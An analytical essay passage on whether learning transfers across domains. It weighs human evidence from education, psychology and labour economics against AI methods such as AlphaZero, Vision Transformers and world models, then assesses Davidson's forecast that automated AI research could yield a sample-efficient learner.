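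"The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming", a meta-analysis, reports an effect size ($g$) of 0.75 for near transfer and 0.47 for far transfer. The near-transfer tests measured programming itself, so that result is mostly evidence that the courses taught what they were meant to teach. It also comes from only 13 studies, and the effect was 0.29 in those that assigned students at random.

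The far-transfer figure is more relevant, and it depends heavily on the control group. Students who learned to program gained 0.64 compared with students who received no alternative teaching, but only 0.15 compared with students who did. About 70% of all the effects came from comparisons with untreated groups, which raises the average.

The figure of 0.64 comes from comparing programming lessons with no extra teaching, and some of it probably reflects novelty and expectations. The figure of 0.15 comes from comparing them with another activity that may itself have improved reasoning, so it could understate the effect of programming. A school choosing between subjects needs the second figure. Learning the answer format can inflate an AI model's score, although expectations can't, and experiments on models seldom include anything like an active control for that.

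The effects also varied by subject.

| Ability tested after learning to program | Effect ($g$) |
|---|---|
| Creative thinking | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | 0.57 |
| Monitoring one's own thinking | 0.44 |
| Reasoning | 0.37 |
| Spatial skills | 0.37 |
| School achievement, mostly science and social studies | 0.28 |
| Literacy | −0.02 |

Scherer and colleagues caution that not all of these differences are statistically significant, and the effect for creative thinking falls to 0.52 without a few extreme results. The mathematics tests were also often close to the training. In several studies, children learned Logo, a language for drawing shapes, and were then tested on geometry. The results in the table resemble those of some of the AI experiments, in which programming practice helped more with mathematics than with subjects that depend on particular knowledge.

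If learning to program steadily built a general ability, longer courses should have produced larger effects. Scherer and colleagues found no relationship between course length and effect size, although courses ranged from 2 to 120 hours. This is weak evidence, because longer and shorter courses probably differed in other ways. Hu and colleagues similarly found that further mathematics practice eventually stopped widening the effects on a model's other subjects.

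These results concern skill transfer and not data saving.

### Do some people learn faster than others?

Schools often care more about later learning than about immediate transfer. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* describes school superintendents who wanted their students to be able to learn for themselves after leaving school. Testing for that ability requires data on how quickly people learn, and educational software now records a lot of it.

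Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, analysed 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 students of mathematics, science, languages and computer science. With the letters changed, their model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=(s+s_i+s_k)+(r+r_i+r_k)\,T,$$

where $p$ is the chance that student $i$ answers correctly on skill $k$ after $T$ earlier attempts. The first bracket is the starting point and the second is the gain from each attempt. Each has an average value, an adjustment for the student and an adjustment for the skill.

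The typical student began at about 65% correct and needed about seven attempts to reach 80%. Students differed far more in where they started than in how fast they improved.

| Attempts needed to reach 80% | Student at the 25th percentile | Student at the 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked by starting knowledge | 13 | 4 |
| Ranked by learning rate | 8 | 7 |

These are direct measurements of sample efficiency, with a stated task and a target score. If they are right, most of the difference in how much practice students need comes from their priors. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, found the same pattern among more than 15,000 students. They work for Carnegie Learning, which makes the tutoring software those students used.

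The result is less secure than the replication suggests. In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) fitted the same model to 26 of the original 27 datasets but used only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. The spread in starting knowledge hardly changed, while the spread in learning rates grew by a median of 118%. If the average learning rate had stayed the same, the gap between slower and faster learners would widen from 8 attempts against 7 to roughly 9 against 6, and starting knowledge would still matter more. But the average rate changed too, and when Lee and colleagues analysed short practice sequences separately, the spread in learning rates was sometimes many times larger than in the full data.

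Two features of the data could produce this. People usually improve quickly at first and then more slowly, so a straight line fitted to 100 attempts is flatter than one fitted to the first ten. Some tutoring software also moves students on once they master a skill, so it records fewer attempts from the fastest learners.

In *Critique of Paper*, Skycak also objects that the model ignores what students learn from the instruction they usually receive before they start practising. A student who understands the lesson at once will answer the first questions correctly, and the model will count this as starting knowledge. Some of the gap between 13 attempts and 4 may therefore be a difference in learning speed after all. This seems the more serious problem, because better choices about which practice attempts to include wouldn't fix it.

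Other studies support a narrower version of the claim. In *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, less prepared chemistry students started lower than their classmates but improved at a similar rate. In such cases, prepared students need less data because they start ahead, but they don't learn faster afterwards. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* reports four experiments in which people learned movement sequences through practice, without deliberate reasoning. No one was consistently better at this than others, although the same people differed reliably in working memory and processing speed. The researchers suggest that slow learning through practice works similarly in most people, while deliberate thinking varies. That could explain why students' learning rates look so similar in software that splits a subject into small skills and corrects every mistake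 immediately.

### General mental ability

Jobs rarely have that much structure, and people's general mental ability predicts how well they learn and perform them. Psychologists estimate this ability from correlations between mental tests, much as Epoch AI and others estimate models' general ability from correlations between benchmarks. In a widely cited 1998 review, Schmidt and Hunter estimated that general mental ability has a correlation of 0.56 with success in job training and 0.51 with job performance.

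*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett et al., 2022) lowered the second figure from 0.51 to 0.31. The difference comes mainly from a statistical correction. When an employer hires only high scorers, its staff all have similar scores, which hides much of the relationship between scores and performance. Researchers correct for this by estimating the correlation among all applicants. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier reviews applied large corrections even to studies of existing employees, where this effect is usually small. The revision reduces the share of variation in performance that test scores account for from about 26% to about 10%.

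Even the lower figure suggests that one broad ability helps in many different jobs. Sala and colleagues use this to explain why some people excel in several fields. They think such people succeed in a second field because they acquire knowledge faster and better than others, not because they mastered the first. That explanation is about the learner, so it is closer to method transfer than to skill transfer. The correlations can't prove it, because a test score at 25 also reflects years of good or bad schooling, and job performance also depends on motivation and experience.

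Training doesn't seem to raise general ability by much. Sala and colleagues describe the effect of education as modest but fairly consistent, and doubt that a few weeks of exercises could do more than years of school. So a person may have a broad capacity to learn without getting most of it from practising any particular subject.

### Moving between occupations

Laboratory tests can't show what happens when someone changes career. Gathmann and Schönberg (2010), in *How General Is Human Capital?*, used employment records of German workers and surveys of the tasks people do in each occupation. They calculated the distance between two occupations $a$ and $b$ as

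$$d_{ab}=1-\frac{\sum_j q_{ja}\,q_{jb}}{\sqrt{\sum_j q_{ja}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j q_{jb}^2}},$$

where $q_{ja}$ is the share of workers in occupation $a$ who perform task $j$. The distance is 0 when two occupations combine tasks in the same proportions and 1 when they have no tasks in common. Here is an invented example with only three tasks.

| Occupation | Calculate | Write letters | Operate machines | Distance from bookkeeping |
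|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | 90% | 50% | 10% | 0 |
| Insurance clerk | 60% | 80% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Welder | 20% | 10% | 90% | 0.67 |

Gathmann and Schönberg found that workers tend to move to occupations with similar tasks, and that the tasks differ less between old and new jobs as workers gain experience. Wages in the old job also predict wages in the new one better when the two involve similar tasks. Gathmann and Schönberg conclude that skills are more portable than economists had thought, because workers who change occupation can keep using the skills the two jobs share.

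This applies Thorndike and Woodworth's theory to the labour market. A bookkeeper keeps most of the value of earlier experience after becoming an insurance clerk, but loses most of it after becoming a welder. Wages soon after a move are roughly comparable to the "jumpstart" in machine learning, so the study is mainly evidence about skill transfer. It doesn't measure how long people take to become competent in the new job.

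The workers also chose their moves. A bookkeeper who becomes a welder may have a talent for welding, or may have lost a job and had no better option, and either would affect the wage. Employers prefer applicants with related experience, even when someone else could have learned the work quickly, so the rarity of moves between very different jobs doesn't prove that people couldn't have made them.

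### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

People's specific skills carry over little from one job to another, but people have a broad capacity to learn. A learner evidently doesn't need much skill transfer to pick up many kinds of work from modest amounts of data. So a model's weak transfer between programming and law doesn't show that no AI system could learn both efficiently.

However, we can infer little about method transfer from the human evidence. Lessons in chess or programming change what a person knows but leave the brain's way of learning much as it was, whereas AI researchers can replace the learning algorithm itself. The failure of chess lessons to improve other skills is therefore not evidence that a better algorithm found through programming would fail in accounting. Successful human learners aren't evidence that it would work either, because people's ability to learn came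 from evolution and years of varied childhood experience, not from mastering one profession.

The similarity of students' learning rates is also easy to misapply to language models, because it comes from comparing people, who all have the same kind of brain. Even the wider spread that Lee and colleagues found in students' first ten attempts, 9 attempts against 6, is only a factor of 1.5, whereas language models seem to need at least a thousand times as much text as children do. Even if priors explain most of the difference between two students, we can't infer how much of the gap between language models and children they explain.

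People and AI models also get vastly different amounts of training. The students in the programming studies had 25 hours of lessons on average, while a model can make millions of attempts. Very long training might produce benefits that a short course doesn't, but it might also do more harm. Learning to program barely changed children's literacy, but when Liu and colleagues trained a model in one simulated environment, its performance in the others usually fell. People seldom lose existing skills when they learn one that doesn't transfer, but AI developers can't assume the same of their models.

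Finally, weak transfer is less expensive for AI than for people. Retraining a thousand programmers as accountants means teaching a thousand people, but a company can train one model on accounting and copy it. The copies can keep their programming skills if the company mixes both subjects in training. An AI company could afford to use far more examples per job than any school does, if it can get them.

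## Do learning methods developed in one domain work in others?

If a better learning algorithm worked in every domain, it wouldn't matter much that a network trained on programming is poor at law, because developers could run the algorithm again on legal data. Davidson thinks that learning algorithms do generalise this well, as long as they don't look highly specialised to the domain they came from. His examples, in an essay for Forethought, are AlphaZero, the Transformer and human learning.

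All three are examples of method transfer. But Davidson's forecast also requires the method to learn the new domain from little data, and his examples are weaker evidence for that.

### One algorithm for three board games

DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero to play Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a more general version without the parts that relied on special features of Go, and applies it to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

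AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Before each move in training, the search uses the network to explore 800 possible continuations. AlphaZero plays against itself, and training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities match the moves the search selected and its estimates match how the games ended. A better network improves the search, which then produces better moves to train the network on.

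The researchers used the same architecture and settings for all three games, except for the amount of random exploration, which they adjusted to the typical number of legal moves in each game. They trained a separate network for each game from random weights, so nothing learned in chess could improve play in shogi or reduce the data needed to learn it. The experiment therefore tests only whether the same learning method works in different games.

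| Game | Opponent | Wins, draws and losses in 100 games | Training games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 | 44 million |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 | 24 million |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | 60, 0, 40 | 21 million |

According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. Silver and colleagues had reasons to doubt that the method would work beyond Go. Go suits the type of network they used, because its rules are the same all over the board and mostly concern neighbouring points. Chess suits it less well, because pawns have extra moves on some ranks and a queen can cross the whole board in one move.

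AlphaZero's method transferred to all three games, but it wasn't sample-efficient in any of them. It took the fewest games in shogi, where it overtook the program Elmo after 110,000 of its 700,000 training steps. That is nearly 4 million games if it played at a steady rate. Someone who plays ten games a day for 50 years plays about 180,000, so AlphaZero needed about 20 such lifetimes of play.

Extending AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi also meant giving up a way of saving data. Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value, so AlphaGo Zero turned each position into eight training examples. Chess and shogi lack these symmetries, so AlphaZero doesn't use them, even when it plays Go. It still beat AlphaGo Zero, but it could always generate more training data by playing itself, using only computation. A company that has only 400 accounting records to train on can't generate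 more of them by self-play.

Chess, shogi and Go are also more alike as learning problems than as games. Each has two players, a grid and no hidden information. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to simulate moves and score finished games. Bookkeeping has no rules from which a program could work out how a customer will respond to a call about a missing payment.

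### The Transformer on images and robots

The Transformer is the network architecture behind most language models. It uses an operation called attention, which lets each token draw on information from the others. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the Transformer to images with as few changes as possible. They cut each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and treated each square like a word, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a sequence of 196 squares.

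The best image networks at the time were convolutional networks, which have the built-in assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The Vision Transformer has very little of this built in, and even has to learn which squares of the image are next to each other.

The Vision Transformer outperformed convolutional networks only when it was trained on a lot of data. Trained on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. The researchers also trained both types on parts of a much larger collection. With 9 million images, one Vision Transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that took about as much computation to run, but with 90 million or more it did better. On the full collection of 303 million, Vision Transformers needed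 only a quarter to a half as much computation as convolutional networks to reach the same performance.

A method can work in a new domain without keeping its sample efficiency. The Transformer improved compute efficiency on images, but it needed tens of millions of training images before it beat networks designed for vision.

After training on the 303 million images, the largest Vision Transformer learned 19 further image tasks from only 1,000 examples each. It averaged 77.6% accuracy, about the same as the 76.3% of a large convolutional network trained on the same collection. So a method that needs a lot of data at first can still learn later tasks from few examples, provided the developer has suitable data for pretraining. Many jobs have no record comparable to hundreds of millions of photographs.

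The Transformer is also only part of a learning algorithm, and the rest didn't transfer as well. Many language models learn by predicting missing text, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried hiding some of the squares and training the network to predict them. In this preliminary experiment, the network reached 79.9% accuracy on ImageNet, 2 points higher than when it was trained from scratch but 4 points lower than when it was first trained on labelled images.

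Davidson also mentions audio and robot control. A Transformer can take in a robot's camera images and output movements, but Patel's robot-arm example suggests that current AI systems still learn robot control inefficiently.

### How a learned world model saves real experience

Other researchers have worked directly on sample efficiency, often by training a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after an action. One of the best-known examples is DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, tested on tasks from video games to robot movement. DreamerV3 trains a world model together with two other networks, an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates how much reward will follow. Learning repeats these steps:

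1. The actor tries the real task, and the program stores what happens.
2. The world model learns to compress each observation into a short summary, and to predict the next summary and reward after an action.
3. Starting from stored moments, the actor tries out actions inside the world model for 16 steps at a time.
4. The critic estimates the reward that would follow after those 16 steps.
5. Training makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward than the critic expected, and less likely if it leads to less.
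6. The improved actor returns to the real task, and its new experience helps to correct the world model.

The program needs less real experience because the actor practises inside the world model. If the program has stored 10,000 real steps, one simulation from each gives the actor 160,000 steps of practice, and it can then start again from the same steps and try something else. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) explains that the actor also practises on the compact summaries rather than on images.

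The simulations are short because errors build up. If each simulated step were right 99% of the time, a 16-step simulation would be entirely right 85% of the time, and a 500-step simulation less than 1% of the time. The critic therefore has to estimate everything further ahead. The actor tries to maximise the total reward

$$R_t=\sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{\tau}r_{t+\tau},\qquad \gamma=0.997,$$

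where $r_{t+\tau}$ is the reward $\tau$ steps ahead and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. A reward 100 steps ahead counts for 74% of its value, and one 1,000 steps ahead for 5%.

A world model reduces the amount of real experience an actor needs, but the actor still trains on as much experience in total, or more, and simulating it takes computation. World models are worth using when real experience is slow or expensive to collect, as with robots. They are less useful for programming, where running the code may be faster than predicting what it would do. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) generally uses real attempts and no learned world model.

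### Making a method general takes work

Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 with the same settings on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, and report that it outperformed algorithms that specialists had tuned for particular benchmarks. It was also the first algorithm to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a sequence of easier tasks. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) says that DreamerV3 performs unevenly and completes the diamond task only occasionally. Hafner and colleagues say that it finds diamonds reliably, but they measure the share of trained agents that find at least one diamond, which can be high even if most attempts fail.

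DreamerV3 is broader evidence for Davidson's claim than AlphaZero, because its tasks differ much more from one another. But it also shows that learning algorithms don't generalise automatically. Hafner and colleagues say that moving a reinforcement learning algorithm from video games to robots normally takes substantial effort, expertise and computation. They avoided this by identifying the differences between domains and designing the algorithm to handle them.

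The size of rewards is one example. If a success earns 1 point in one game and 10,000 in another, a network that learns well from the first may become unstable on the second. DreamerV3 puts such numbers on a compressed scale based on

$$\text{symlog}(x)=\text{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1).$$

This turns a reward of 1 into 0.69 and a reward of 10,000 into 9.2, so the second is 13 times as large as the first instead of 10,000 times.

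EfficientZero combines a world model with a search like AlphaZero's. The original version worked for games with a short list of possible actions, such as pressing a button, but not for robots, whose joints can move by any amount. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) works for both. It samples a few possible actions and spends most of its search on the promising ones. It also reanalyses old experience with its latest model, so it can learn more from each real step. It beat DreamerV3 by a large margin across several domains when both had only 50,000 to 200,000 interactions.

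One of those tests allows 100,000 actions in each Atari game, or about two hours of play. Researchers usually convert the results to a common scale:

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\text{agent's score}-\text{random player's score}}{\text{human score}-\text{random player's score}}.$$

A value of 1 matches the human score. EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43 across the games, with a median of 1.29, both above the human level. The median is the better guide because a few very high scores can raise the average. This is strong evidence that an algorithm can learn some unfamiliar tasks without any pretraining in about as much time as a person would spend on them.

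EfficientZero V2 still does badly on some games that require long exploration before the first reward. A world model can't simulate a reward that the agent has never come across. People do better because they already know, for example, what keys are for, which gives them some idea of where to look.

Recorded experience can replace some of the exploration. In 2025, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained Dreamer 4 on 2,500 hours of people playing Minecraft. The agent then practised only inside its world model and obtained diamonds without interacting with the real game. It did better than earlier systems trained on about 100 times as much recorded play. The world model also learned most of the effects of a player's actions when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included mouse and keyboard inputs.

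That could matter for office work if companies have screen recordings but few detailed logs of workers' keystrokes and clicks. But the 2,500 hours used to learn one game is more than a year of full-time work. A world model of an office would also have to predict how customers and colleagues respond, and the Minecraft result doesn't show how many recordings that would take.

### Learning rules discovered by machines

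People designed all of these methods, but Davidson expects AI systems to design the sample-efficient ones. Methods that machines have already discovered are therefore a closer test of his claim.

*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh et al., 2025) describes an automated search for an update rule, which determines how an agent changes in response to experience. Many agents learned with a candidate rule, and the search adjusted the rule to increase the reward they earned. The rule discovered using Atari games beat existing human-designed rules on those games. It also did better than several leading algorithms on benchmarks that hadn't been part of the search. This is direct evidence that a machine-discovered method can transfer. However, the new benchmarks were also games or simulated environments, and the aim was high scores rather than learning from very little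 experience.

Results for learned optimisers are less encouraging, and suggest that even a method trained on many tasks may not be better than existing ones on new tasks. An optimiser sets how much each of a network's weights changes during training. Metz and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network called VeLO to do this, using about 4,000 months of processor time on a wide variety of tasks, and reported that it needed no tuning for new ones. Rezk and colleagues (2023) tested it independently and found that one of its settings did need tuning for each problem, and that it wasn't faster than standard optimisers at reducing the training error.

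Training on cellular automata, described earlier, is partly automated. People designed the method, but a program generates the training data from random rules. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) counted the cellular-automata tokens when measuring how much faster their models learned, so the method saves data even in the strong sense. Their largest model needed the equivalent of about 61 billion tokens to reach the level an ordinary model reached after 98 billion.

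The best version of the method depended on the domain. Lee and colleagues measured the complexity of the generated patterns by how much a file-compression program could shrink them. Code benefited most from patterns that shrank to between 30% and 40% of their original size, and web text from patterns that stayed above 50%. The real data differed in roughly the same way, with code shrinking to 32% of its size and web text to between 60% and 70%. A developer who used the best patterns for code in every domain would therefore lose some of the benefit on web text.

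The gains on reasoning tests were also uneven. With 32 attempts per problem, the share of school mathematics problems that a model solved rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. Lee and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement on the programming test HumanEval. They tested models of up to 3 billion parameters, so the method might help frontier models more or less than it helped these.

### Improvements that didn't carry over from ImageNet

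For about a decade, researchers measured progress in computer vision by accuracy on ImageNet. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) tested whether that progress helped with practical tasks. The researchers took 19 types of image network pretrained on ImageNet, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, and fine-tuned each on six datasets that people had collected for purposes such as medical screening. The table gives the trend among networks that scored above 70% on ImageNet, with every task measured on a scale from 0 to 100.

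| Task | Training images | Gain for each 10 extra points on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Locating proteins in cells | 22,582 | 2.9 points |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap photographs | 14,071 | 1.1 points |
| Detecting melanoma | 46,372 | 0.5 points |
| Diagnosing disease in cassava leaves | 17,118 | 0.2 points |
| Grading eye damage from diabetes | 2,930 | 0.1 points |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | 21,600 | 0.0 points |

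The satellite result is weak evidence about transfer, because most of the networks already scored above 99%. The eye images are better evidence. Fang and colleagues gave two networks the same larger images, additional data and more varied training examples. The newer methods in the table made almost no difference, and here too a 152-layer network scored 0.890, slightly below the 0.896 of a similar 50-layer network. There was still room to improve, since the winner of a public competition on the same data reached 0.936. Better ImageNet architectures didn't raise the scores, but varying the colours and shapes of the training images could add about 0.03 on its own.

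An earlier study by Kornblith and colleagues had found consistent gains on 12 other datasets, including ones of food, birds and cars. Fang and colleagues point out that all 12 came from the web, as ImageNet did. Tests on those 12 alone would not have shown that progress on ImageNet fails to carry over to eye scans and cassava leaves. It would also have been hard to guess which practical tasks would benefit, because microscope images of cells benefited most even though they look much less like ImageNet than photographs of leaves do.

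These results are compatible with Davidson's claim. Convolutional networks became popular because of ImageNet and went on to work across computer vision, including on all six of these tasks, although many later refinements didn't help. Davidson's argument therefore depends partly on whether a future sample-efficient algorithm is a new basic method, as convolutional networks were, or the product of many refinements. A single new method that cut data needs a hundredfold would probably help in many domains even if part of the gain were lost, but much less might carry over if the gain came from dozens of small improvements tuned on programming tasks.

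Fang and colleagues tested networks that had already learned from ImageNet, so their study doesn't isolate method transfer. They cite a cleaner comparison by Tuggener and colleagues (2021), who tried 500 convolutional architectures on other datasets. When they trained the networks from scratch, accuracy on these datasets correlated poorly with accuracy on ImageNet. The correlation was higher when they fine-tuned pretrained networks. Some of the apparent transferability of an architecture may therefore come from what its pretrained weights have learned. Both studies measured final accuracy rather than how much data each network needed, so they are only indirect evidence about sample efficiency.

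### The argument from evolution

Davidson's third example is the human learning algorithm. He says it evolved for hunting on the savanna, with no attempt to make it work elsewhere, yet people use it for reading, abstract mathematics and every modern job. AI companies can aim for methods that transfer and measure whether they do, so he expects them to be in a much stronger position than evolution was.

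The argument is convincing as proof that such a learner is possible. Humans did not evolve to understand tax law, but a trainee accountant can learn it without seeing millions of tax returns.

The argument is much weaker as evidence that learning methods usually transfer. Evolution produced the learning abilities of every animal species, but only humans do algebra. Davidson picks the species whose learning turned out to be general, so the example is little evidence of how likely the next algorithm developed for a narrower purpose is to transfer.

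Besides hunting on the savanna, early people had to learn languages, make tools, recognise useful plants and work out what other people wanted, and they spread into very different climates. This variety may have favoured general learning. AI companies that develop an algorithm mainly on programming and mathematics might put it under less pressure to generalise, unless they deliberately add variety.

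Modern work has also adapted to human learners. Mathematicians have spent centuries improving their notation, and teachers have worked out which order of topics students can follow. Employers design jobs that people can learn in a few years, because they couldn't fill them otherwise. So human learning suits modern jobs partly because people shaped the jobs to suit them. An AI system could use the same textbooks, but they might suit it less well if it learned very differently.

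### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

The no-free-lunch theorem for optimisation, mentioned earlier, has a counterpart for learning. If all possible tasks are equally likely, every learner does equally well on average on cases it hasn't seen.

Suppose an accountant has marked ten invoices as right or wrong, and two programs, $A$ and $B$, have to judge an eleventh, $x$. Let $F$ be the set of all possible rules that agree with the accountant's ten marks, including absurd ones such as "the eleventh invoice is wrong because it is the eleventh". For every rule in $F$ that makes $x$ right, there is another that makes it wrong and is otherwise identical. Exactly half of the rules therefore agree with any answer a program could give:

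$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\mathbf{1}[A(x)=f(x)]=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\mathbf{1}[B(x)=f(x)]=\frac12.$$

Neither program can do better than a coin toss on average, however well designed it is. This holds even with a thousand marked invoices, because half of the rules that fit them would still classify the next invoice as wrong.

The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a learner that works well on every conceivable task. Any algorithm that learns from few examples has to make assumptions about its tasks, and can be expected to transfer only to domains where those assumptions roughly hold. For example, accountants in practice treat similar invoices in similar ways, so a program that assumes this will do better than random guessing.

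Human jobs have some features in common. Programming, accounting and law all use written language, involve causes and effects, and include goals that people can break into steps. An algorithm that assumed only these features could work in all three. The theorem doesn't show how much data those assumptions would save, and people's ability to learn many jobs is better evidence on that point than any theorem.

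Convolutional networks have built-in assumptions about images, so they need fewer images to learn from, but those assumptions are useless for data with no spatial layout. The Transformer has fewer built-in assumptions, so it works in more domains but needs more data to learn what a convolutional network starts with. Pretraining can reduce this trade-off by letting a network learn assumptions from a large dataset before it trains on a small one.

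### Testing whether a method transfers

Davidson suggests that developers could find methods that transfer by working on an algorithm using some digital tasks, such as programming and mathematics, then testing it on very different ones. His examples include the video game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and "byzantine government IT systems". Developers would also test the algorithm on a few real-world tasks, and repeat the process until they found an algorithm that transferred well. He considers success across such different digital tasks strong evidence that an algorithm would also work in the real world.

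This test should catch an algorithm that relies on peculiarities of programming. It is less likely to catch one that relies on something most digital tasks have in common, such as quick feedback, easy repetition and a complete record of what happened. Similarly, the 12 web datasets looked varied, but good results on all of them didn't predict good results on medical images. If developers keep changing an algorithm until it passes, they are also partly fitting it to the test tasks, so they would need to keep some tasks back until the end.

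The few real-world tasks in Davidson's test could therefore be more informative than many more digital ones. Fang and colleagues found some support for this. On five of their six datasets, a network's average accuracy on the other real-world tasks helped predict its accuracy on that dataset, even after they accounted for its ImageNet accuracy.

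## Could automated AI research produce a system that quickly learns other jobs?

Davidson thinks it could. In the essay he wrote for Forethought in September 2026, he guesses that AI will learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. The argument needs four premises:

1. AI companies automate AI research.
2. The automated researchers find a learning method that needs no more data than a person does.
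3. The method works on real jobs as well as on the digital tasks the researchers used to develop it.
4. AI companies can collect enough data about each job within months.

None of the premises requires skill transfer, because Davidson relies entirely on method transfer. But the premises depend on one another. For example, if the new method needed far more data than a person does, collecting that data would take longer than the months Davidson assumes.

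### How much AI research do AI systems do now?

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models.

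METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. If that estimate is right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without the assistance, compared with 1.9 times with it. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up on messier work could be smaller.

People still run the research, and The Indian Express reports that most of the acceleration comes from staff using models as assistants, though METR sees signs that autonomous contributions will soon matter more. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most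 informative.

The more dramatic figures are self-reported. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who use its most capable internal model estimated that they are, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that were true of everything that matters to progress, one would expect the pace of progress to more than double, unless something else, such as computing power, is limiting the research. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey, partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI says that the tenth of its researchers who use AI most went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 in one summer, which measures their usage rather than its benefits.

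It's unclear whether this acceleration will sustain itself. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, in data or anything else. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed information came in, according to extracts that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam calculated in September, before METR published, that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

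Davidson thinks data shortages could significantly delay the automation of AI research. Code is plentiful, but there is much less data showing good research judgement, such as which experiment to run next. If reinforcement learning keeps generalising poorly, companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build practice environments for most parts of the job. Reed told Transformer something similar, listing skills such as coordinating dozens of research projects and running enormous computing clusters. Still, AI companies are better placed to overcome data shortages in AI research than in any other occupation, because the work happens in their own offices, where they can study each failure and build training data to fix it.

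### Can data-hungry models invent a learner that needs little data?

In June 2026, Patel ended *The data black hole at the center of AI* by asking whether AI systems that learn inefficiently could solve the research problems that keep them from learning as humans do. He has since answered yes. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

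Patel argues that AI research depends on things current models are good at. The work involves trying a great many ideas, combining ones from neighbouring fields and seeing which of them train better models, and it doesn't require a model to learn a new profession quickly. He cites mathematics as a precedent, where models went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to, by OpenAI's account, solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Critics reply that models still don't ask deep new questions or invent new fields. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, where companies mostly want a method that works and care little about the theory behind it.

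He also argues that even the big breakthroughs needed less originality than people suppose. Several groups were using attention before the Transformer appeared in 2017, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas told him that somebody could have invented it two years earlier. That is easier to say in hindsight, because a researcher in 2015 didn't know which of thousands of possible combinations would work. Testing each one takes a training run, whereas checking a formal proof by computer takes little compute. Reed said that new paradigms are probably where automated researchers will be weakest.

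Davidson lists four routes to a sample-efficient learner, and any one of them might be enough:

- *Better training from scratch.* People show that an algorithm can learn from this little data, and an explosion would squeeze many years of research into one.
- *In-context learning.* Models already learn from far less data in a prompt than in training. Davidson thinks learning a whole job this way would need "neuralese", meaning that the model stores its working notes as internal representations instead of words.
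- *Synthetic data.* A model could turn a small amount of real data into a large amount of practice, as EfficientZero does with games. The total would stay high, but the company would have to collect less.
- *New paradigms.* If deep learning hits a limit, AI companies could search for something else, with huge numbers of automated researchers working in parallel.

He isn't sure that training from scratch will reach the human level, but expects some combination of the four to do so.

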